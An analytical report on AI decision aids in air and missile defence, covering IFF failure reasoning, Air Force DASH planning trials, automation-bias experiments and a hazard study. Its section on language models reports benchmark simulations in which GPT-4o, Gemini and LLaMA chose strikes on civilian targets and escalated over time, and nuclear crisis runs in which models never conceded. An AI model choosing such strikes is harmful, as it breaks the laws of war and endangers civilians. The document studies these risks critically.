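Navy officials said the IFF problem affected other ships besides Gettysburg. They reported spending more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis and said work on the software was continuing across the fleet. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives for its surface ships and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to build the lessons of such accidents into future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

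The captain left his post in January 2025. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" against others but refused to name them or describe the penalties. One senior official told reporters he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that might happen. New software can fix the known faults, but a future crew on watch could still be unaware of a new one.

### When silence comes from a broken sensor

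Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts of the investigation blame AI for the shoot-down, but the case exposes a weakness that both the crew and a learned aid could have. An aid that receives no friendly reply has to work out whether the aircraft is not friendly or the identification equipment is not working.

Suppose that one in ten contacts approaching the carrier is a missile, so the odds are 1 to 9. A working IFF system gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft, and a missile never replies. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile (1 ÷ 0.02), which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 85. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison with a system that may be broken. If *f* is the chance that IFF has failed and shows no replies at all, silence multiplies the odds by

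1 ÷ [*f* + 0.02 × (1 − *f*)]

| Chance that IFF has failed | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 48% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even a one in ten chance that IFF has failed removes most of the evidence. An aid without information about IFF failures would still give 85 per cent, however badly IFF was working.

Extra sensors can make the error worse. Suppose the aid is also set to assume that Link 16 shows 95 per cent of friendly aircraft, and treats the two systems as independent. A missing Link 16 report multiplies the odds by another 20, and the probability of a missile reaches 99 per cent. If both systems are down, the missing reports carry no information, so the correct figure is still 10 per cent.

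A learned model may never calculate these factors explicitly, but training can lead it to behave the same way. If all its training examples came from ships with working IFF, a missing reply nearly always meant that the aircraft was not friendly. Engineers often fill gaps in a model's input with zeros, and if they also use zero for "no reply", the model cannot distinguish a broken interrogator from a missile that does not reply. They could instead give the model a separate input for the health of each sensor and train it on examples in which they switch sensors off.

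Someone still has to detect the fault, and a self-test can miss an intermittent one if it runs between failures. A more direct check is to query an aircraft whose identity is certain, such as the helicopter landing on the cruiser's deck. If its valid reply does not appear on the display, the lack of a displayed reply from other aircraft is little evidence of their identity.

This information also has to accompany the track. The label "unknown" could mean to staff on the carrier that the cruiser had queried the jet and got no reply, that the cruiser's IFF was faulty, or that nobody had queried the jet. A track could carry the time of the last valid IFF check and the condition of the equipment that made it. An aid at the next command level could then discount the cruiser's label, and the staff could see that their own data might be better.

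The same applies to information from people. If the aid had used the crew's belief that every friendly aircraft had landed, it might have started from a 90 per cent chance of a missile instead of 10 per cent. A warning about IFF would then have left the figure at 90 per cent. The aid would also need a record of who supplied the list of landed aircraft, and when.

If IFF really fails 11 times a day, a crew may stop noticing warnings about it. A rule that forbids firing whenever IFF is in doubt could let a real missile through. A commander can judge how much to trust a classification by how well its inputs are working, but identifying the object still takes other evidence, such as its flight path or a call to the carrier.

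### Losses in the Gulf in 2026

US forces lost more aircraft to friendly fire during the war with Iran. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation. Reports conflict about which weapon was used. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, but The Independent's *Trump shrugs off Kuwait shooting down US planes with American patriot missiles* (2026) reports President Trump saying that the Kuwaitis had fired Patriot missiles. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz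 and was in good condition. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports Central Command's preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft"; the full investigation continues. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the Kuwait losses to AI within days but cited no evidence that AI was involved, and Central Command has not announced a finding of AI involvement in either incident.

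## Trials of AI planning aids in air operations centres

No investigators have blamed a learned model for any of these shoot-downs. Public evidence about newer AI aids comes from trials, most of which concern planning. Software proposes a "course of action", a plan for which forces should do what and in what order, and officers compare it with plans that people wrote. The trials show how fast the software works and whether planners find its plans sound, but they provide much less evidence of whether a plan suits the ships, batteries and squadrons that would carry it out.

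### An air plan in 30 seconds

An early trial of a software planning agent took place in February 2022 at Kalkar Sky, a computer-assisted exercise in which a German air headquarters sought certification to serve NATO's rapid-reaction force. Meeuwissen (2025), in *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2*, traces the project to a German-led NATO study that began in 2017. Researchers watched headquarters staff at a 2019 exercise and found that planning large attacks by mixed groups of aircraft took the most work. They then built the agent to plan such attacks and trained it on thousands of scenarios.

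The agent matched aircraft and weapons to targets and chose routes that accounted for enemy forces. At Kalkar Sky it worked from the same data as the human planners, and the commander could choose between its plans and theirs. It produced a limited air plan within 30 seconds, and could produce others when the staff changed its settings. People could then add details such as timings.

Meeuwissen calls the agent successful but notes that the trial was very small. He does not report how often the commander preferred its plans or how many were workable. The agent attacked only known targets and did not have to deal with darkness or bad weather. The trial did not evaluate defensive fighter operations or air-to-air refuelling in detail, so it showed little about air defence or whether the aircraft would have had enough fuel.

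The agent would also save less time than its speed suggests. A NATO air headquarters takes 72 hours to turn a day's plan into action, partly so that units know what is coming and can prepare aircraft and munitions. The agent could shorten the work at headquarters but, as Meeuwissen points out, AI cannot speed up the units' preparations. By the time of his article, the project's organisers were looking for a team within NATO to continue the work.

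### The DASH experiments

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a larger series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign targets from control centres and radar aircraft. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, and each of the 2025 experiments tested software for one of them. Companies and a team of military programmers wrote most of the software during the experiments, which each lasted about two weeks.

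| Experiment | Task for the software | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | Under 10 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
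| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure released |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write courses of action | No figure released | No figure released |

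*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force release, describes the first experiment, in which US and Canadian battle managers handled one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The baseline makes the results more informative than a demonstration would be. But the crews had already had some practice when they used the software, which may explain part of the sevenfold improvement, though probably not all of it.

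### Counting the time to check a plan

Officers gave very different figures for the software's speed in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software produced plans 400 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, described recommendations as 16 times faster. The two officers may have measured different things.

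Claude's comparison also leaves out the time it takes to check the software's plans. He said some would not have worked and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cited a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Battle managers told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

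If an officer needed two minutes to check a plan for mistakes like these, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew spent writing its own three. If the officer checked only the three plans that the software ranked highest, the whole process would take just over six minutes and still save time, but the saving would then depend on how well the software ranked the plans.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read. The release also says that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and estimates that one change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

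Ohlund expects people's role to change as the software improves. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he distinguishes a person who helps to create the options from one who makes a final decision after the computer has prioritised and sequenced them. The second person may never see a good option that the software ranked 250th. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options by the commander's intent, so a theatre commander and a battery commander could need different rankings of the same list, like the two aids at the airfield.

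### Why 97 per cent beat 48

In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to problems including an air strike, a damaged air base and a disabled Navy ship that was drifting and needed protection. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. The Air Force has not published the rates for the other tools. An average across all the tools might better show what a typical one could do.

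The test conditions and the crews' experience may help explain why these trained professionals scored low. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under pressure. The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included data on missiles and jammers. The crews forgot or misremembered some of it, but the best tools did not. Most crew members knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal data and networks.

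The best tool also benefited from preparation by its developers, who had reorganised all the data, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This is a legitimate part of building an aid, but a headquarters would have to repeat it whenever the data changed.

The result suggests that well-prepared software can outperform people who are under stress and working outside their specialism. This matters for air defence because a mass attack could put a crew in a similar position. The result doesn't show that the software would outperform an experienced Patriot crew at planning the defence of its own site.

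It is also unclear what "viable" meant. The public accounts attribute the evaluation to the Air Force but do not describe the judges or the criteria, or state whether the judges knew which plans came from software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. A plan that is viable in that sense can still need work before use.

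Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. However, DASH 3 was a weaker test for the subtle mistakes seen in DASH 2, because its simulation could not fully represent weather, which had caused the mistake in Claude's example. Staff instead introduced weather problems by hand, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund did not consider any of the tools ready for operational use. Writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

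### Three tools in a row

The Air Force connected the three kinds of software in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose the weapons, and a third added supporting forces such as an escort or a jamming aircraft. Different companies supplied the tools, and government software passed data between the tools.

An early mistake could therefore affect every later step. If each tool were right nine times out of ten, and none could catch another's mistakes, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The first tool's task is the most relevant to the shoot-downs. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the software identified and categorised objects before matching forces to them. If the first tool labelled a returning fighter as a missile, the other two could work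 correctly and still produce a plan to destroy it. In July 2026 Ohlund's team was still analysing the data, and he reported only that early trends resembled those of previous experiments.

The best-known figure from MASH comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could complete five or six with the software. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, adds that the crews also served as expert evaluators, while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it makes the improvement hard to interpret, because the crews had another week of practice and were judging software adapted to their preferences.

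Another two-week experiment followed in July. According to Henley in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, a member of the Space Force led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. That change is a useful test for any aid whose advice depends on who may fire at what. The release does not describe how well the tools adapted.

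### Would the units have agreed?

The DASH 2 tools could assign weapons from other services, including the Army's THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers. DASH 2 was therefore the experiment closest to missile defence, although its basic scenario was an attack on enemy territory. Battle managers told DefenseScoop that having more weapons to choose from was useful but challenging. One sergeant said he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems.

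An aid is particularly helpful to an Air Force crew that would think only of aircraft, because it can suggest a destroyer. But that crew is poorly placed to notice when a destroyer is the wrong choice. The ship's captain might know that a launcher is broken, or that moving the ship would leave a carrier undefended. None of the published accounts describes the crew of a destroyer or THAAD battery reviewing the recommendations that concerned them.

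These local problems could add up. Suppose a plan needs strike aircraft, a tanker, a jamming aircraft and a destroyer, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a problem that is missing from the planning data. The chance that all four can do their part is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 per cent. Judges who used only the planning data could call every such plan viable, although about one in five would fail.

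A plan can also look sound to the planners but fail because another unit does not understand it, as happened in the Red Sea. An evaluator who checked only the targets, weapons and fuel might have found nothing wrong with the plan for the strikes on Yemen.

MASH and the July experiment came closer to testing the tools across organisations, because the crews included Space Force personnel who could judge how the tools used space systems. But these personnel were part of the planning crew and did not play a separate unit that could refuse an order. Meeuwissen likewise describes a commander at Kalkar Sky choosing between plans, but not squadrons responding to them.

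A future trial could give people playing a ship or battery some facts that the planning tool lacks, let them decline its recommendation, and measure whether the tool produces a workable alternative in time. This would test for one of the failures that Cruz and colleagues rated highest, a strategic aid that cannot process a refusal.

Information can also get lost on its way up the chain of command. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager lacks the authority to order space or cyber operations, and so prepares options for a general who has it. He wants computers to prepare those options. The general would then receive options that software had assembled at a lower level, and might not know what it had left out. Rear Admiral Less was in a similar position in 1988.

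Timing limits how far these results apply to air defence. Planning that takes just under a minute would be quick enough for a distant aircraft, but it would use most of the 90 seconds a ship may have to respond to a sea-skimming missile.

### Language models and the choice of targets

Some planning aids use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write plans in ordinary language. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets in a simulated air war. Newer models have since replaced all three.

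Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed countries, all controlled by the same model. Each turn, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran each model ten times in each of three settings that differed only in region (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East), for a total of 90 simulations.

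| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberate attacks on civilian targets violate the laws of war, so even one is serious, but they were a small part of what the models did. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, and 3.47 is about 1.4 per cent of that. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

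The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war continued. Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are too rough to predict deaths, but they can be used to compare turns.

Region had no statistically significant effect on the number of civilian strikes. But Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant after Drinkall corrected for multiple comparisons.

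Since the situation was otherwise identical, these differences probably came from what the models had learned about the regions. A navy that tested such an aid only in a Pacific scenario would not discover that it recommended more strikes elsewhere. The finding of no effect on civilian strikes is weaker, because ten runs per model and region are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Drinkall makes a similar point and calls for more runs.

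He also acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged them to attack, and that he had no human players for comparison. Without that comparison, the benchmark can rank the models but can't show whether an aid would make a military staff's choices better or worse.

The benchmark has little bearing on identifying aircraft. The models saw no radar tracks or IFF replies, did not have to decide within seconds, and chose targets to attack rather than deciding whether to defend themselves. The benchmark is more relevant to planning aids like those in DASH 3. Some of those aids may use language models, as Ohlund's warning about models that don't know military jargon suggests.

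Research on newer models has focused on strategic decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment by Payne in which leading models ran opposing states in a crisis. The norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. They sometimes reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. The paper also cites evidence that models may change their decisions when someone rewords a prompt or runs it again. Two headquarters with the same model and the same facts could therefore receive different advice. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites work by Guey and colleagues that found systematic geopolitical biases across languages and types of model, so the regional differences in Drinkall's results may not be limited to the models he tested.

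*WARBENCH* (2026) raises the concern that developers mostly judge military language models by tactical success. An aid that learns to maximise enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat old mistakes from wars of attrition. Similarly, an air defence aid that maximises the number of targets destroyed could use up interceptors that the theatre needs the next day.

### Connecting national and theatre defences

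Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, would bring language models into theatre headquarters. Drinkall reports that the Pentagon awarded the work in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The software is meant to draft operational plans and orders and test them in automated wargames. The US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific would use it first, followed by all the other combatant commands. Like the destroyer's aid in the hazard study, Thunderforge would then serve regions with very different conditions, and its developers would have few real campaigns to learn from.

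Contracts like this one show what the Pentagon intends to build, but sometimes it is unclear whether the plans include language models. Drinkall's list of military projects includes Thunderforge, which explicitly includes them, and the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and detects threats for several commands. He only infers that Maven uses language models.

Two other American programmes connect the defences themselves. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links previously separate radars and launchers, so a battery can fire at a target tracked by another unit's radar. The Army approved it for full-rate production in 2023. Conventional statistical methods can combine radar tracks, so this function is not evidence that IBCS relies on machine learning.

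Golden Dome is a plan to defend the United States against missiles. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for interceptors and tracking sensors in space, and for a review of the missile defences that protect US forces and allies abroad. Sensors used for both homeland and theatre defence could give a theatre commander earlier warning, but they could also send one mistaken classification to the national and theatre levels at the same time.

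## Experiments on how far people follow an aid's identification

Whether a mistaken classification leads to a launch depends partly on whether people at each command level accept it. Automation bias can lead them to accept it, but they can also make the opposite error and reject a correct classification, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion". Two experiments have tested for these errors by having people decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, a task close to air defence.

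### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

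The recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they followed advice that contradicted them. The advice was right in a random half of the rounds, so it contradicted participants about half the time, regardless of skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

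Horowitz and Kahn also combined measures of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score switched to the AI's answer 20 per cent of the time. As scores increased, the rate rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

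More data support the rise than the fall, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42. The coefficients give 16 per cent only for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19 per cent. However, the unadjusted averages level off earlier, so the bend may be real.

A larger difficulty is that the switching rate mixes sensible deference with automation bias. Participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure should follow a well-tested aid whenever the two disagree, if they believe it is right nine times out of ten. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy in deciding when to switch rose from about 50 per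 cent to nearly 70 per cent.

The harder rounds raised switching by three to four percentage points, about twice the effect of describing the adviser as well tested. But these rounds had both less time and less visible evidence, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against what they saw.

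| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimate for the cadets has a wide margin of error because it is based on only about 20 errors.

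Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion. They found almost no difference in aversion between the groups and concluded that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not made them less reluctant to take correct advice.

This count seems to wrongly include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If 702 people each play five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involve AI advice, there should be about 1,560 such rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. Someone who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI recommend "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. This would also explain why the public appears to have rejected about 90 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence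 in one's first answer, but the problem seems to be larger than that. Their figures for automation bias are sounder, because a person can only follow wrong advice by giving up a right answer.

It is also uncertain whether training made the difference, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not predict errors once the model controlled for which group a person belonged to. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause, and they call for tests of sergeants, other services and older officers. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate,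 appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that training could be effective, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a headquarters where such descriptions were accurate. In the experiment, the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on the quality of the advice.

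### Advice from a machine, a colleague or a superior

Neither experiment tested the effect of approval from a higher command, which is also an assurance. Each participant worked alone, and no adviser had any authority over them. Participants had seconds to give a first answer, but the published descriptions mention no time limit for reconsidering it. The design also excluded errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the aid raised no alarm, as the destroyer's crew did with the drone swarm.

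Other experiments have varied the source of the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half moved towards the adviser's recommendation, and those who changed their decisions cited their own reasoning rather than trust in the adviser. *Leading the Convoy* asked 29 members of US special operations forces and 126 students to choose a route when a human aid and an automated one disagreed. *Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* comes closest to a test of authority. In it, pairs of cadets work on a survival problem with a human or robot that is designated as the expert but cannot give them orders.

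*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Officers trusted the AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. Their rank made only a limited difference. The survey measured what officers said they would trust, which may differ from what they would do with a track on the screen. It also did not vary the rank of the person endorsing the AI's advice.

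None of these experiments compares how people respond to the same wrong identification with and without a higher command's approval. Researchers could easily add this comparison to the West Point design. If approval doubled the error rate from 8 to 16 per cent, they would need about 255 wrong recommendations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several decisions. The cadets received about that many wrong AI recommendations in the easier rounds. Researchers would also have to vary whether the higher command had its own evidence, because it is reasonable to defer to staff who have checked a flight plan.

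### Why people ignore good advice

Experiments on whether people follow a machine's advice can seem to contradict one another. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's random opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both experiments. But the U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes research in which many people ignored advice from a machine that was always right.

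Self-confidence may explain much of the difference. The Army's researchers suggest that many people trust their own abilities far more than a computer's. In the robot experiments, people whose first answer was wrong were less confident and changed it more readily. Similarly, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. A crew that has drilled one procedure for years may be very confident in it, even when it does not fit the situation.

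Cruz and colleagues built the first of their three scenarios around such a crew. An intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. Commanders work out a response from their standard procedures while a strategic aid works out its own. If the two differ, the crew has to choose between them before the missile arrives. The team rated 15 failure modes under four hazards:

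| Hazard | Failures by the crew | Failures by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Response too late | No decision in time (high); procedures with the aid not followed in time (low) | Late recommendation (low); recommendation not updated (low) |
| Ineffective countermeasure | Conflicting recommendations (high) | Wrong countermeasure calculated (moderate); misfire handled wrongly (high or moderate) |
| Wrong object targeted | Outdated procedures (low); limited training (moderate) | Wrong impact calculation (moderate); fault in another system missed (moderate) |
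| Interceptor at the wrong place or time | Decision delayed by conflicting recommendations (high); wrong procedures or training (moderate) | Wrong impact calculation (high); recommendation not updated (high) |

The team rates the scenario's overall risk as moderate and considers the failure to decide in time its greatest risk. It rates the misfire high in its detailed assessment but moderate in its summary, though the simple average rounds to moderate either way. It rates the failure to update a recommendation low under one hazard and high under another, mainly because it assumes in the first case that engineers will program the updates and in the second that the aid may not follow the crew's procedures.

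The team calls the scenario's problem a "trust deficit", but distrust appears mostly in the reasons for the ratings. The list also omits the case of a crew that accepts a bad recommendation without question. For most of the failures, the team proposes keeping the aid and the crew on the same up-to-date procedures and having the aid take account of the crew's recommendation. This would reduce disagreements, but an aid that always follows the crew's procedure cannot warn them when the procedure is wrong. And if the aid uses the crew's opinion as an input, its agreement partly repeats that opinion, which is another form of double counting.

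### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

CSET compared the Army and the Navy to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage trust in a machine. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer similar levels of automation, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify a track and taught them that the equipment could fail. In some of the 2003 accidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so human approval was not an effective check.

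CSET concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that neither approach removes the risk. The evidence supports this but can't show that organisation matters more than technology. A Patriot battery and a cruiser differ in crews, displays and missions as well as policies, and CSET excluded time limits, workload and stress from its study.

The Vincennes case is also a weaker example of distrust than CSET suggests. Aegis had recorded no aircraft type, and the crew believed one piece of machine data, an IFF reading, while overlooking others. CSET nonetheless writes that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise this, and Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion.

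CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence of a sceptical culture. The manual warns that IFF may be faulty and advises getting more aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short, it tells the crew to assume that a contact without the correct reply is an enemy. So even a crew trained to doubt IFF would treat a missing reply from a broken unit as a sign of attack if it had no time to check.

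### Can training cure misplaced trust?

The main evidence for training is the cadets' lower error rate and Hawley's finding that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. If they are right, an army could reduce it without waiting for new software.

CSET's aviation cases are evidence against relying on training alone, because airline pilots train extensively and regulators monitor them. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot shut off. The crew then faced so many alerts that they failed to recognise a stall, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators of the Boeing 737 Max accidents found that pilots did not respond to a new automated system as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed.

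A more accurate aid can also make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an aid mislabels 30 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, and its crew accepts 8 per cent of those labels, the cadets' rate. The crew would wrongly fire at 2.4 aircraft on average. If engineers cut the mislabelled aircraft to 10, but the crew grows complacent and accepts 18 per cent of the wrong labels, it would wrongly fire at 1.8. Wrong shots would fall by only a quarter, although the aid made two-thirds fewer errors.

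The cadets' result also applies only where people can check the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to verify. Rear Admiral Less and the battery that shot down the Tornado were in much the same position as participants in those rounds. Training can teach people to look for contrary evidence, but they can find it only if their displays and data links show it and they have time to look.

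Training therefore probably helps, but the evidence does not show that it largely cures misplaced trust. Time pressure could plausibly be the dominant influence, but this is also unproven because neither aircraft-identification experiment varied time alone. An experiment could test both effects by training a random half of the operators, then giving some in each half ten seconds to accept or reject an identification and others a minute. Even a well-trained operator may have little freedom to reject an identification if standing procedures favour the aid. Kahn and colleagues note that if such procedures demand more trust than an aid's accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than the operator.

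## Engineering proposals for aids that work across levels

Operators can question a recommendation only if they have the time and the evidence, so engineers have also proposed changes to the aids. Some proposals would settle disagreements between command levels, and others would stop one report from being counted twice or warn a crew when a situation is beyond what an aid can handle reliably. Few have gone beyond a design or a small simulation.

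### Remedies in the hazard study

Cruz and colleagues propose a remedy for each failure in their scenario of an airfield with two conflicting aids. In their conclusions, they also propose monitoring and wargames to address bias and drift.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What engineers would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Joint requirements for all the services | Strategic aid cannot process a refusal | Which aids must work together, and who writes the requirements |
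| Compatibility testing | Strategic aid cannot process a refusal | Which disagreements to test, and the pass mark |
| Response-time standards | Recommendation updated too late | The number of seconds for each kind of threat |
| Live exchange between aids | Local response not reported upwards | What each message contains, and what happens if the link fails |
| Algorithms that accommodate several recommendations | No procedure for refusals; wrong forces sent by either level | Whose priorities count |
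| Continuous monitoring of output | Bias and drift | Which change should raise an alarm |
| Wargames and exercises | Bias, early in development | Who plays the local units, and whether they may refuse |

Engineers could build the tests, time limits and data exchange once they had these details. The team also proposes algorithms for three of the seven failures, including the lack of a procedure for refusals, and expects them to find the best action from all the aids' information. This proposal only restates the problem, because no algorithm can settle the dispute at the airfield until a commander decides how much the airfield is worth compared with other sites.

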